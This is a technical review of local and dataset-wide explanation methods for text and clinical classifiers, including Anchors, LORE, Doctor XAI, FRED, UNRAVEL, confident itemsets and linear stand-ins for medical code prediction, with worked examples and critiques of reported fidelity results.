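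The default software can also include words that the classifier ignores in other cases. Lopardo and colleagues ran it 100 times on a text containing "indie", which their classifier ignored, and the word appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. They suspect the approximate search is the cause, but their analysis shows that estimating precision from samples is enough to break the guarantee.

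#### Words that occur many times

A word can also drop out of the anchor because the text repeats it. Suppose a model predicts sepsis only if a note contains both "infection" and "hypotension", and the note has one "hypotension" and five copies of "infection". If we keep "hypotension", the prediction changes only if all five copies disappear, which has a probability of 1/32. The precision is about 0.969, so "hypotension" alone is the anchor. With four copies, the precision would be 0.9375, just below the threshold, and the anchor would need both words.

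This property is awkward for hospital notes, which may mention the main diagnosis many times. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed the effect with the default software on a model that looks for "very" and "good". When the review contained five copies of "very" instead of four, the word usually disappeared from the anchor. LIME deletes all copies of a word together, so it would give the two words about equal weight.

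When several sets of words are each sufficient for a prediction, Anchors also reports only the shortest. The earlier example model makes its prediction if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". For a review with all three words, Anchors gives the rule "food", which is correct but omits that "about" and "everything" together are also sufficient.

#### Linear models

For a linear model, let uⱼ be the coefficient of word j times its inverse document frequency, a factor that is larger for words found in fewer documents. The text contains mⱼ copies of the word, and the anchor keeps aⱼ of them. Since each remaining copy has an even chance of deletion, the model's score has

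mean μ = λ₀ + ½ Σ uⱼ(mⱼ + aⱼ) and variance σ² = ¼ Σ uⱼ²(mⱼ − aⱼ),

where λ₀ is the intercept. With many words, the score is roughly normally distributed, so the precision is approximately Φ(μ/σ), the probability that a standard normal value is below μ/σ. Adding one copy of a word with positive u to the anchor raises the mean by u/2 and lowers the variance by u²/4.

Under a further condition on the intercept, the search adds words in decreasing order of u until the rule is precise enough. It never includes a word that counts against the prediction. The proof's error bound is loose. At best it is 7.15/√d for a text with d distinct words, so it falls below 0.05 only for texts with more than 20,000 distinct words. In simulations, the approximation was much more accurate than the bound guarantees, even for short texts.

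LIME can rank the same words differently from Anchors because its weights for a linear model also depend on how often each word occurs. If "pain" has u = 2 and occurs three times, while "lactate" has u = 5 and occurs once, LIME puts "pain" first and Anchors starts with "lactate". Both rankings describe the model correctly, since LIME's reflects the effect of removing all copies of a word and the anchor's that of a single copy.

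Lopardo and colleagues compared the predicted words with the default software's anchors for logistic regression on three sets of reviews. The average Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between the two sets of words, was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDb. They take this as confirmation, but the overlap of about a third on Yelp and IMDb is weak support. For predictions in which the model's confidence was below 0.75, the overlap was higher, at 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 respectively.

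When a model is very confident, many different short rules preserve its prediction. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) point out in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the official Anchors software isn't designed to return the best anchor in such cases and selects one at random. The anchor it returns may therefore be only one of many equally good rules.

They also tried neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, using the model's sensitivity to each word in place of a fixed coefficient. The overlap was 0.45 to 0.76 across all positive predictions. These networks also received TF-IDF scores, so the result may not apply to a classifier that uses word order.

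### Borderline predictions and laboratory values

An anchor becomes long when the prediction is close to the decision threshold. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, the model gave a probability of 0.57 that a man earned more than $50,000, and his anchor contained nine of his twelve recorded attributes. A reader can infer from this length that almost any change could reverse the decision, but the rule applies to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases.

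Anchors also needs continuous measurements to be grouped into bins, and the Alan Turing Institute warns that the resulting thresholds can be arbitrary. Suppose a model predicts sepsis if lactate exceeds 2.0, and the patient's value of 2.3 falls in a bin from 1.5 to 2.5. If half the patients in that bin are below 2.0, a rule based on that bin alone has a precision of 0.5. To raise the precision, the search will then add other measurements, such as heart rate or age, if they are associated with higher lactate. The resulting rule could be precise and still suggest that the model uses measurements it ignores.

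### LORE: a decision tree with counterfactual rules

LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018, gets its rule from a decision tree. It generates neighbours of the input, some with the same prediction and some with a different one, and trains the tree on them, using the original model's predictions as labels. The path the input follows through the tree becomes the rule. Paths that end in a different prediction become counterfactual rules, which describe what would have to change. LORE selects those that require the fewest changes.

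For the toy model, two trees fit the four versions of "no infection" perfectly. One tests for "no" first and immediately predicts "not septic", so its rule is just "no". The other tests for "infection" first and then for "no", so its rule contains both words. The two words score equally on the standard criteria for choosing a split, so the choice between these rules is arbitrary.

However, both trees give the same counterfactual rule, which predicts sepsis if the note contains "infection" but not "no". This rule shows that "infection" would count as evidence if "no" were absent, which the anchor omitted. Unlike a linear surrogate, a tree can represent this interaction exactly.

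The disadvantage is that a tree's overall fidelity doesn't guarantee the precision of any one path. If few neighbours follow the patient's path, a tree could agree with the original model on 95% of all neighbours and still disagree with it on half of those on that path. Anchors checks the precision of the rule it displays, and a LORE-style explanation needs the same check.

### Doctor XAI: rules for a history of diagnoses

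Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020) adapted this approach to patients' hospital histories in *Doctor XAI*. The model they explained was Doctor AI, a recurrent neural network that processes visits in sequence and predicts the diagnoses at the next one. They trained it on 7,499 patients from MIMIC-III who had at least two visits. Each visit is a set of hierarchical ICD-9 codes, in which the digits before the dot name a general condition and those after it add detail.

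The method first finds the *k* most similar real patients. It measures the similarity of two codes by their positions in the hierarchy:

similarity = 2D / (s₁ + s₂ + 2D),

where D is the number of steps from the top of the hierarchy to the codes' closest shared category, and s₁ and s₂ are the steps from that category down to each code. If two codes sit directly below a category three steps from the top, their similarity is 6/8 = 0.75. If they share only the top, it is 0. Two further algorithms combine these values into a distance between visits and then between whole histories, allowing for different numbers of visits.

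Doctor XAI then

1. creates altered versions of the similar patients by removing whole groups of related codes;
2. runs the original model on these altered histories;
3. converts each history into one number per code, adding ½ if the code occurs in the last visit, ¼ if it occurs in the one before, and so on;
4. trains a decision tree on these numbers and the model's predictions;
5. reads off the path that the patient being explained follows through the tree.

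Removing related codes together prevents a near-duplicate from substituting for a removed code. In one example, a patient has seven distinct codes belonging to three general conditions. Removing codes separately allows 128 combinations, many of which leave part of a condition in place, while removing whole conditions allows only eight. But the tree's training data then can't show the effect of removing one specific code and keeping the rest of its group.

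The numbers in step 3 preserve the order of visits, but the tree's simple thresholds favour recent ones. A code that occurs only in the last visit gets 0.5, while one that occurs in both of the two visits before it gets 0.375. A single threshold works well for a recent diagnosis, but the tree needs several tests if the original model responds to how often a diagnosis recurs. In the paper's example, one condition requires code 584.5, a form of acute kidney failure, to appear at least once in the last three visits.

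One tree predicts all the diagnoses together, so the rule explains the model's whole list of ten predicted diagnosis groups. A clinician can't tell from the rule which earlier diagnosis led to which prediction.

#### Fidelity and its limits

Panigutti and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 patients. They measured decision fidelity on altered histories held back from training, using an F1 score that counts all diagnosis groups together. The table gives the average score for three versions of the method and three numbers of similar patients.

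| Use of the hierarchy | k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To select patients and remove codes | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| To select patients only | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Not used | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

With ten similar patients, the full method is clearly ahead, but with 50 its lead over the version without the hierarchy is only 0.01. Using the hierarchy to select patients but altering their codes with independent random noise gave no advantage at k = 10, so most of the benefit seems to come from how the method alters the histories.

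The comparison may still favour the full method because each version is tested on neighbours it generated. Removing groups of codes from ten patients can produce histories that closely resemble each other, and these are probably easier to predict than histories with random noise. A fairer test would evaluate all three trees on the same real patients.

Another reported measure, called hit, is the share of diagnosis groups on which the tree matches the model for the patient being explained. It was 0.98 or higher for all the trees trained on altered histories, but a tree that predicted no diagnoses would still score 0.96. The model predicts ten of the 272 diagnosis groups, so such a tree would agree with it on the other 262.

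The original model was also weak at the task. Its top ten predictions contained 35.0% of the diagnoses at the next visit, compared with 38.3% for a baseline that listed the most frequent earlier diagnoses. Panigutti and colleagues say they wanted to explain the model's predictions, not to predict well. This aim is reasonable for testing an explainer, but a faithful rule for this model would still be a poor guide to a patient's future diagnoses.

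### FRED: the smallest set of words to remove

FRED approaches the problem from the opposite direction to Anchors. Instead of finding words that preserve the prediction when they stay, it looks for the smallest set that lowers the model's confidence when they go. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, define the drop for a set of words c as

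drop(c) = average confidence over all altered texts − average confidence over those without any word in c.

By default, FRED generates about 3,000 altered texts, changing each word with probability one half. It replaces the word with a placeholder or, in a variant called FRED-pos, with a word of the same grammatical type and the opposite sentiment. It tries single words first, then pairs, and so on up to ten words, and stops when the drop in confidence reaches 15% of the average confidence. It also scores each word and shows the least altered texts that changed the predicted class.

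The average confidence in "not septic" over the four versions of "no infection" is 0.75. Without "no", it falls by 0.25, a third of the average, to 0.5. FRED therefore returns "no", as Anchors does. But it also gives "infection" a score of −0.25, and its counterfactual example is the note "infection", which the model calls septic. The score and the example show the reader that "no" was cancelling the effect of "infection".

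FRED can behave unexpectedly because it measures the drop in confidence from an average rather than from the intact text. Suppose a model flags any note that contains "sepsis" or "bacteraemia", and the note contains both. The average confidence is 0.75 and falls to 0.5 without "sepsis", so FRED can return "sepsis" alone. But the model still flags the note when only "sepsis" is deleted, because "bacteraemia" remains. Deleting the returned words and running the model once more would reveal this.

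FRED's estimates are also less reliable for large sets of words. FRED sets the number of samples so that, for any given set of up to ten words, at least one altered text probably lacks all of them. A single word is missing from about 1,500 of the 3,000 texts, but a particular set of ten is missing from only about three, and averaging over so few texts gives a very unreliable estimate of the drop.

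Lopardo and colleagues compared FRED with other methods on 100 positive IMDb film reviews, classified by RoBERTa, a large neural text classifier. Their measures included sufficiency, which is the fall in the classifier's confidence when only the highlighted words remain (lower is better), and comprehensiveness, which is the fall when those words are removed (higher is better).

| Method | Share of words highlighted | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
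|---|---|---|---|
| FRED with placeholders | 6.9% | 0.201 | 0.249 |
| FRED-pos | 3.8% | 0.454 | 0.209 |
| LIME | 3.8% | 0.348 | 0.219 |
| SHAP | 3.8% | 0.621 | 0.149 |
| Anchors | 3.7% | 0.463 | 0.228 |

FRED with placeholders has the best scores, but it also highlighted almost twice as many words as the others, so the table doesn't show that it would score best with explanations of equal size. The differences in comprehensiveness are small compared with the variation between reviews (standard deviation about 0.4). The same paper reports results for DistilBERT, but that model was right on only 50% of the IMDb reviews, no better than guessing, so its scores are of little use for comparing the explainers.

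Anchors' sufficiency score needs particular care because an anchor only has to preserve the prediction when about half of the other words remain, whereas the sufficiency test removes all of them. An anchor can therefore meet its own 95% requirement and still score poorly on the sufficiency test.

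## Learning rules from a whole set of predictions: UNRAVEL, MUSE and confident itemsets

Anchors and FRED build a rule from altered versions of one text. An analyst can instead run the original model on a large collection of real documents and look for patterns in its predictions. The resulting rules form a dataset-wide surrogate, and a reader explains one patient's prediction by picking out the rules that apply to that patient. This avoids invented text, but the analyst doesn't see how the model responds when a word is removed.

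Two groups developed such methods for text: Madhumita Sushil, Simon Šuster and Walter Daelemans in Antwerp, and Milad Moradi and Matthias Samwald in Vienna. Their results date from 2018 to 2021. Most of the text classifiers they explained were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text word by word and keep a running summary. Transformers, which relate all the words of a text to each other directly, have since largely replaced LSTMs. The Vienna group tested one transformer, BioBERT. The Antwerp group's published code, *rnn_expl_rules* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2020), is for LSTMs. Applying it to another classifier requires new routines for training and calculating gradients.

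### Why they turned to real documents

In *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, Moradi and Samwald (2020) explain that they wanted to avoid the unrealistic inputs that random perturbation produces. Miok and colleagues add that averaging over many altered texts can blur a pattern that matters in only a few of them.

The Antwerp group of Sushil, Suster and Daelemans (2021) objects, in *Contextual explanation rules for neural clinical classifiers*, that lists of important words don't show how the words combine. They also find that the rules earlier methods produce are often insensitive to the network's parameters. Their method, UNRAVEL, therefore gives the rule learner scores taken from inside the network.

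### The 2018 predecessor

In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) began with a small neural network that sorted newsgroup posts into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. For each post, they calculated how much a tiny increase in each word's TF-IDF value would change the network's output for the class it had predicted. They multiplied this gradient by the word's value and kept only the sign, so a word counted as +1 if it supported the predicted class, −1 if it opposed it, and 0 if it was absent.

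They kept 1,000 of the 30,346 words and passed the signs to RIPPER-k, which adds conditions to a rule until it fits one part of the data and then removes those that don't help on another part. The algorithm learned separate rules for each class, using the network's predictions as the correct answers.

The rules reached a decision fidelity of 0.80, measured as the average of the F1 scores for each class (macro-averaged F1). Precision was 0.95 and recall was 0.69, so a rule that applied nearly always matched the network's prediction, but the rules missed about three in ten of the posts that the network assigned to a class.

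Single words were often enough to identify posts about space. One rule for electronics required the word "used" to support the prediction and eight other words, including "key" and "medication", to be absent. This rule mostly listed what the post was not about, which was accurate but not very informative.

The 0.80 score is also the best of many attempts. Sushil and colleagues ran RIPPER-k with 50 random seeds and various settings, and the scores had a standard deviation of 10 to 18 points, depending on the class. They kept the best rule set because a worse one would leave it unclear whether the network or the rule learner was at fault. That's a sensible way to find a good description, but a single run will probably score lower.

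### UNRAVEL step by step

The 2018 network received a bag of words and couldn't use word order. UNRAVEL extends the idea to LSTMs, which can. An LSTM represents each word as an embedding, a list of perhaps 100 numbers, so there are 100 gradients per word instead of one. UNRAVEL

1. calculates the gradient of the predicted class's output with respect to each word's embedding, multiplies it by the embedding number by number, and adds up the products to get one signed score per word;
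2. combines the word scores into scores for skipgrams, the word sequences with gaps described earlier, and keeps the important ones;
3. replaces each skipgram's score in each document with one of five importance levels;
4. trains a rule learner called PART on these levels, with the network's predictions as the correct answers.

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2019), in *Synthetic dataset to explain and evaluate rules learned by RNNs*, scored a skipgram by averaging its words' scores. Averaging loses information because a strongly positive word and a strongly negative one can cancel out, making the skipgram look unimportant. The 2019 version also had only three levels (positive, negative and absent), whereas the five levels can separate strong influence from weak.

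PART builds part of a decision tree, turns one branch into a rule, sets aside the documents that the rule covers, and repeats the process on the rest. The result is a decision list, which a reader must work through from the top. The tenth rule applies only to documents that the first nine didn't cover, so a faithful explanation of its predictions also has to show that the earlier rules didn't apply. That is manageable for a list of 16 rules but not for one of 196.

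### Synthetic notes with a known labelling rule

An explanation of a clinical model is hard to check when nobody knows which words should matter. Sushil and colleagues assembled artificial notes from real sentences in MIMIC-III and labelled them by a fixed rule. They didn't want to rely on human judges, because the network may solve the task differently from a person and medical experts aren't always available.

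Each note had 17 sentences. One mentioned an infection (pneumonia or empyema, meningitis, endocarditis, or the word "infection" itself). Six mentioned clinical signs, one for each of the following:

- abnormal temperature;
- abnormal white-cell count;
- altered mental status;
- fast heart rate;
- fast breathing;
- high blood sugar.

The remaining ten were other sentences. A note counted as septic if the infection and at least two of the six signs were not negated. This made 49% of the notes septic. Because every note mentions an infection and all six signs, a classifier has to use the negations to separate the classes.

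The researchers trained four LSTMs of different sizes and checked whether the highest-scoring words were the ones that determined the label. In "No evidence of infection was found. Altered mental status exists", seven words count as important: "no", "evidence", "of", "infection", "altered", "mental" and "status". If five of the seven highest-scoring words are among them, the accuracy is 71.4%.

Multiplying the gradient by the embedding recovered more of these words than two alternatives that used only gradients, but still only 26.0% to 50.2% of them on average. The share was lowest for the most accurate classifier, which had a macro-F1 of 0.97 on the task. This classifier's gradients were smaller and more spread out, and its rules consistently had more conditions.

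The low share could come from the word scores or from the network, because the comparison tests both together. The labelling rule determines which words cause a note to be labelled septic, but the network learned only from the labels and may have found other cues that work nearly as well. If so, the share could be low even if the scores are right.

The rules from the 2019 talk also show that a short rule can omit part of the logic and still match nearly every prediction. One predicts sepsis if "infection" and "tachypnea" (fast breathing) both have positive scores, and it was right for 1,263 of the 1,285 notes it covered (98.3%). The labelling rule requires at least two of six signs, but this rule checks only one. If each of the other five signs had an even chance of being affirmed, at least one would be present in 31 of 32 notes, so leaving out the check for a second sign would rarely matter.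 Expressing the full requirement would take 15 rules, one for each pair of signs.

### How closely UNRAVEL's rules matched the networks

UNRAVEL's 2020 version reports fidelity as macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. On the synthetic notes, its rules scored between 98.2 and 99.97, while rules learned without gradients scored between 75.7 and 84.3. Using gradients therefore raised fidelity by at least 13.9 points, which fits the group's argument that rule learners need information from inside the network.

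The researchers also explained a sepsis classifier for real MIMIC-III notes. On discharge notes, 16 rules reached a fidelity of 97.9. Without discharge notes, fidelity fell to 77.3, even with 196 rules. Discharge notes probably made the task easier because clinicians write them at the end of a stay, when they can name the diagnosis, so a few phrases would be enough to predict the network's output. The lower figure is more relevant to a model that must warn of sepsis during the stay.

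On SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, UNRAVEL scored 80.2 with 87 rules, while Anchors scored 70.3 with only 10. Anchors' rules test only which words a sentence contains, whereas UNRAVEL's test importance scores, which may contain the answer.

### Do the importance scores give away the prediction?

UNRAVEL calculates its scores relative to the class that the network predicted. In a two-class model the two probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. A word that raises the probability of sepsis therefore gets a positive score when the network predicts sepsis and a negative one when it doesn't.

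Suppose a model adds 1 point for "infection" and 3 for "hypotension", and predicts sepsis if the total exceeds 2. A note with only "infection" gets 1 point, so the model predicts no sepsis. "Infection" counts against that prediction, so its score is negative. A note with both words gets 4 points, so the model predicts sepsis and the score of "infection" is positive. The rule "if the score of 'infection' is negative, predict no sepsis; if it is positive, predict sepsis" would be right for every note that contains "infection", but it leaves out "hypotension", the word that changed the prediction.

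This would be a form of label leakage, in which the construction of an explanation reveals the predicted class. It is inferred from how UNRAVEL calculates its scores, not measured. A rule from the 2019 talk, similar to the one in the example, predicts "non-septic" if "infection" has a negative score, and was right for 2,899 of 2,985 notes. But that rule may not involve leakage. If the sign refers to the septic class, a negative score could mean that the network recognised "no evidence of infection" as a negation, which an explanation should report. The talk does not specify which class the sign refers to, so both interpretations are possible.

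The scores probably don't always reveal the prediction. A word's sign provides no information about notes that don't contain the word, and in an LSTM a word's effect can change direction with its context, unlike in the additive example. If the scores always revealed the prediction, UNRAVEL wouldn't need 196 rules to reach 77.3. With four classes, as in the 2018 study, a positive sign reveals less, because it shows only that the word supported whichever class the network chose.

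Researchers could measure the leak in two simple ways. The first is to calculate every score towards the same class, such as sepsis, whatever the network predicted. The second is to keep the skipgrams that UNRAVEL selected but give the rule learner only the presence or absence of each one. If fidelity stayed near 98 in the second test, the gradients would have helped by selecting good skipgrams. If it fell to about 80, most of the gain would have come from the signs and levels of the scores, and the first test would show whether that gain was due to the leak.

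Even without a leak, a reader who has only the text can't apply these rules, because whether a word such as "infection" counts as positive or negative depends on a gradient that can only be computed from the network. Calculating the gradient towards the predicted class also requires already knowing the prediction. The rules can still describe what the network did, but they can't help a clinician anticipate what it would do with the next patient.

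### MUSE: rules for separate regions of the data

MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations) uses conditions that a reader can check. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, designed it to describe a model with compact sets of rules, each for a well-defined region of the data. *How do I fool you?* (2019) describes the result as nested if-then statements with two levels. The outer condition selects a group of cases and the inner ones describe the model's behaviour within it. For a sepsis model, a made-up example might be:

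- if the patient is over 65: if lactate is high, predict sepsis; if lactate and temperature are normal, predict no sepsis;
- if the patient is 65 or under: if lactate is high and blood pressure is low, predict sepsis.

The age condition could express an interaction that a weighted list would lose by averaging. MUSE chooses rules by balancing fidelity on a training dataset against seven measures of how easy the rules are to understand, such as the number of rules.

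Moradi and Samwald criticise two parts of MUSE's design. First, MUSE builds its conditions from frequent itemsets, which are combinations of values that occur often in the data. In text, the most frequent words usually help little in predicting the class, while a rare word such as "ribavirin" may be enough to determine it. Second, MUSE discourages overlapping rules so that each region has one clear answer. Moradi and Samwald argue that a model can be uncertain where two classes overlap, and that an explanation should show this. The force of the second objection depends on the explanation's purpose, since a reader who needs a quick overview may prefer unambiguous rules.

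### Confident itemsets

The Vienna group's method, CIE (Confident Itemsets Explanation), looks for values that are strongly associated with a predicted class, however rare they are. An item is a word or a measurement range, and an itemset is one or more items that occur together. Moradi and Samwald define its confidence as

confidence(itemset, class) = P(itemset | class) / P(itemset),

where "class" means the class that the original model predicted. Suppose the model labels 50 of 100 notes septic, 30 notes mention meningitis, and 27 of those 30 are among the septic ones. The formula gives 0.54 / 0.30 = 1.8. But the confidence values in the paper's examples never exceed 1, so they look more like the standard definition of confidence, which is the share of notes with the itemset that the model assigned to the class. Here that is 27/30 = 0.9.

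The difference matters when one class is common. For an itemset unrelated to the class, the printed formula gives 1, while the standard definition gives the class's overall share of the data. In the paper's income example, working 31 to 45 hours a week has a confidence of 0.776 for the lower income class. About three quarters of the people in these census data belong to that class, so the association is very weak, even though 0.776 passes the example's threshold of 0.7.

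To mine the itemsets, CIE

1. groups the cases by the class that the model predicted;
2. calculates the confidence of every single item in each class and keeps those that reach the threshold;
3. combines the itemsets it has kept into larger ones, and keeps a larger one only if it and all its subsets reach the threshold;
4. stops at a maximum size or when it finds no new itemsets.

The requirement in step 3 keeps the search short, but it excludes some of the interactions that rules are supposed to capture. The phrase "not bad" may reliably predict a positive review even if neither word does so alone. CIE would drop both words in step 2 and never examine the pair. It finds only pairs of words that each predict the same class on their own.

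### Scoring one case

To explain a prediction, CIE lists all the confident itemsets that occur in the input and adds up their confidence for each class. The surrogate predicts the class with the highest total. If classes tie, it predicts the more frequent one, and if no itemset matches, it defaults to the most frequent class overall (Moradi and Samwald, 2020, *Explaining black-box text classifiers for disease-treatment information extraction*).

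For the question "Where is Mile High Stadium?", the class for miscellaneous locations gets 0.888 from "where", 0.666 from "stadium" and 1.0 from the pair, a total of about 2.55. The class for counts gets 0.666 from "mile". The winning class is right, but its total counts "where" and "stadium" separately and then again as a pair, so it isn't a probability and is a poor measure of how certain the model was.

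Another question asked which singer's theme song was "When the Moon Comes over the Mountain". The LSTM classified it as a question about a mountain. CIE's totals were 0.666 for that class, from "mountain", and 0.661 for dates, from "when". These totals help developers find errors, because they show a plausible cause of the mistake and a close second candidate, which a single anchor wouldn't show. But the margin of 0.005 means that CIE only narrowly matched the network.

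### How well CIE matched the original models

The table compares CIE with LIME and MUSE on decision fidelity, which here means the share of matching predictions. It covers three text datasets and a medical dataset that uses biomarkers to separate people with thyroid disease from others.

| Dataset and original model | CIE | LIME | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC questions (50 topics), LSTM | 0.925 | 0.859 | 0.754 |
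| Film-review phrases, LSTM | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.722 |
| Text messages (spam or not), LSTM | 0.910 | 0.832 | 0.731 |
| Thyroid disease, neural network | 0.882 | 0.896 | 0.829 |
| Thyroid disease, support vector machine | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.811 |
| Thyroid disease, boosted decision trees | 0.870 | 0.873 | 0.817 |

CIE had a clear lead on text. On the thyroid data, LIME led for the neural network and CIE led for the support vector machine (a classifier that separates the classes with a boundary as far as possible from both). The two were nearly level for the boosted trees. Moradi and Samwald think LIME benefits from continuous measurements that have a roughly linear relationship with the outcome. CIE instead groups the measurements into ranges that the user chooses.

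MUSE did better on other tabular data and beat LIME on the income and reoffending datasets. Its text scores come from a version that Moradi and Samwald wrote themselves, which used the presence of frequent words as conditions. These scores support the criticism of using frequent words, but they are weaker evidence of how well MUSE's developers could have adapted it to text.

A more serious doubt about CIE's own scores is that it is unclear from the paper whether the researchers mined the itemsets and measured fidelity on the same predictions. CIE has no minimum frequency for itemsets. In its list for questions about substances, "ribavirin" has a confidence of 1.0 and occurs in 2.9% of the questions in that class, which may be a single question. Under the standard definition, a word that occurs only once always has a confidence of 1.0, whatever the model predicted. If CIE is scored on the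 same question, the word helps it reproduce a prediction it has effectively memorised. Mining on one set of documents and scoring on another would remove this doubt. It would also help to compare CIE with always choosing the most common class, especially for the thyroid data if most of the people in it are healthy.

Shortening the explanations lowers fidelity. To describe a whole class, CIE selects a subset of its itemsets, balancing fidelity and coverage against size and overlap. On TREC, this selection reduced fidelity from 0.925 to 0.887.

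Twenty researchers and postgraduates in AI and related fields also rated explanations from 1 to 5 for clarity, size and relevance. CIE averaged 3.41, LIME 2.83 and MUSE 1.74, and MUSE scored 1.24 on text. These ratings suggest readers like short itemsets with a number beside them, but the scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### BioCIE: medical concepts and a transformer

Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification*, adapted the method to medicine as BioCIE. Its items are concepts from UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies. The program MetaMap finds these concepts in the text. In a sentence about chemotherapy for brain metastases, MetaMap found "Chemotherapy" and "Non-Small Cell Lung Carcinoma", but also "Role" and "Patients". BioCIE relies on the confidence threshold to filter out such general concepts.

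The researchers tested BioCIE on three tasks, each with its own dataset. BioText contains over 3,500 short passages, which the classifier sorts by the relationship between a disease and a treatment. AIMed contains over 2,000 passages that may or may not describe an interaction between proteins. The third dataset has over 550 articles about 26 hereditary diseases. One of the original models was BioBERT, a transformer trained on biomedical publications. The table shows decision fidelity for BioBERT's predictions.

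| Dataset | BioCIE | LIME | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioText | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.775 |
| AIMed | 0.925 | 0.852 | 0.788 |
| Hereditary diseases | 0.889 | 0.830 | 0.755 |

BioCIE also led for an LSTM and a support vector machine, and it beat LIME by 0.059 to 0.128 in all nine comparisons. The consistency is encouraging, but the researchers held back only a tenth of each dataset for testing, which leaves about 55 articles on hereditary diseases. BioCIE's lead over LIME for BioBERT on that dataset amounts to about three articles. In addition, LIME worked with words while BioCIE worked with concepts, so it's unclear how much of the lead came from using itemsets and how much from using medical vocabulary.

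To reach a fidelity of 80% for BioBERT, BioCIE needed an average of 4 itemsets per prediction, compared with 5.5 word weights for LIME. Very short descriptions of a whole class had much lower fidelity. In the disease-treatment paper, ten itemsets per class gave a fidelity of 0.698 for BioBERT, and fifty gave 0.890.

That paper may not be an independent second test on BioText. Its six fidelity scores for BioBERT and the LSTM match those in the BioCIE paper to three decimal places, although the two papers describe different set-ups. It describes a test set of 20% of the passages and a version of MUSE that used concepts, while the BioCIE paper describes a 10% test set and a version that used words. These set-ups would be unlikely to produce six identical scores, so one paper may have reused the other's results, or one of the descriptions may be inaccurate.

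### Whether an associated concept is one the model uses

CIE and BioCIE receive only the documents and the model's predictions. In Moradi and Samwald's example explanation for a passage about small-cell lung cancer, the itemset containing the disease and "Combination Chemotherapy" has a confidence of 1.0. They suggest that the classifier has learned to look for diseases and treatments, but acknowledge that another classifier might predict the same class by looking for the word "treatment". If the two classifiers agreed on every document, BioCIE would report the same itemsets for both.

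MUSE has the same limitation. *How do I fool you?* deliberately exploits the problem with correlated features that Rudin raised about COMPAS. MUSE was changed to prefer features that users consider relevant and omit those they consider problematic, and whether race and gender appeared in the rules affected users' trust. The paper shows that someone could produce a reassuring rule set for a biased model without making the rules' predictions noticeably less accurate.

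Mined rules are still useful for finding suspicious patterns. Sushil and colleagues recall a rule-based system that associated asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but acting on it could have been dangerous. If a risk model had learned the same pattern, a clinician would be able to see it in a confident itemset linking asthma to low risk. The itemset alone wouldn't show whether the model responds to the word "asthma" or to something else in those patients' records.

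UNRAVEL has an advantage here because its gradients measure how the network responds to each word, so two networks with the same predictions can get different rules. But a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change in a word's embedding, which may differ from the effect of removing the word.

To find out whether a model uses a concept, we have to change that concept in the input. An analyst can take real documents that contain the concept, replace it with a plausible alternative and run the model again. This reintroduces altered text, but only for the few concepts in the explanation, so a clinician can read each altered sentence and reject those that make no sense.

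## Replacing a medical coding model with linear stand-ins

A dataset-wide surrogate can also be a set of linear models instead of rules. In *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022) fitted one linear model for each code that a hospital can assign to a patient's stay.

Linear stand-ins are practical for medical coding. A discharge summary in MIMIC-III has about 16 codes on average, and each needs its own explanation. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, consider LIME and KernelSHAP too computationally demanding for the task. An analyst can build linear stand-ins using only the original model's predictions on existing notes, even if the model is proprietary.

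### One linear model per code

The main model that Wood-Doughty and colleagues explained is DR-CAML, a neural network that covers 8,922 codes. For each code, it calculates attention weights, which set how much each position in the text counts towards that code. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues introduced the model in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018), where they presented the most heavily weighted stretch of text as the explanation.

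To build and use the stand-ins, Wood-Doughty and colleagues

1. ran DR-CAML on the discharge summaries and saved its probabilities;
2. reduced each summary to a bag of words, which discards word order;
3. fitted one linear regression per code to the logarithm of DR-CAML's probabilities, with a penalty that sets weak weights to zero;
4. explained a code by finding the four consecutive words with the highest average weight and showing them with five words on either side.

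The stand-ins are trained without the true codes. Each has about 50,000 weights and trains in minutes. All 8,922 together have up to 446 million weights, around 70 times as many as DR-CAML, but the collection is readable because a reader looks at one code at a time and only has to add up word weights.

Step 4 shows a phrase, but the linear model scored only its separate words.

### Good ranking, poor decisions

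The table shows how well the stand-ins agreed with DR-CAML on held-out notes. For comparison, it includes an ordinary logistic regression trained on the true codes without DR-CAML.

| Agreement with DR-CAML | Stand-ins | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation (ranks) | 0.794 | 0.036 |
| Pearson correlation (values) | 0.498 | −0.195 |
| Macro AUC | 0.980 | 0.734 |
| Macro F1 | 0.052 | 0.012 |
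| Micro F1 | 0.416 | 0.353 |

A nearly perfect AUC of 0.980 can occur with a very low F1 of 0.052 because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while F1 depends on which scores reach the threshold of 0.5. If DR-CAML gives a code to ten notes with probabilities of 0.6 to 0.9, and the stand-in scores those ten between 0.2 and 0.4 and every other note below 0.1, the AUC is 1. The F1 is 0 because none of the stand-in's scores reaches the threshold.

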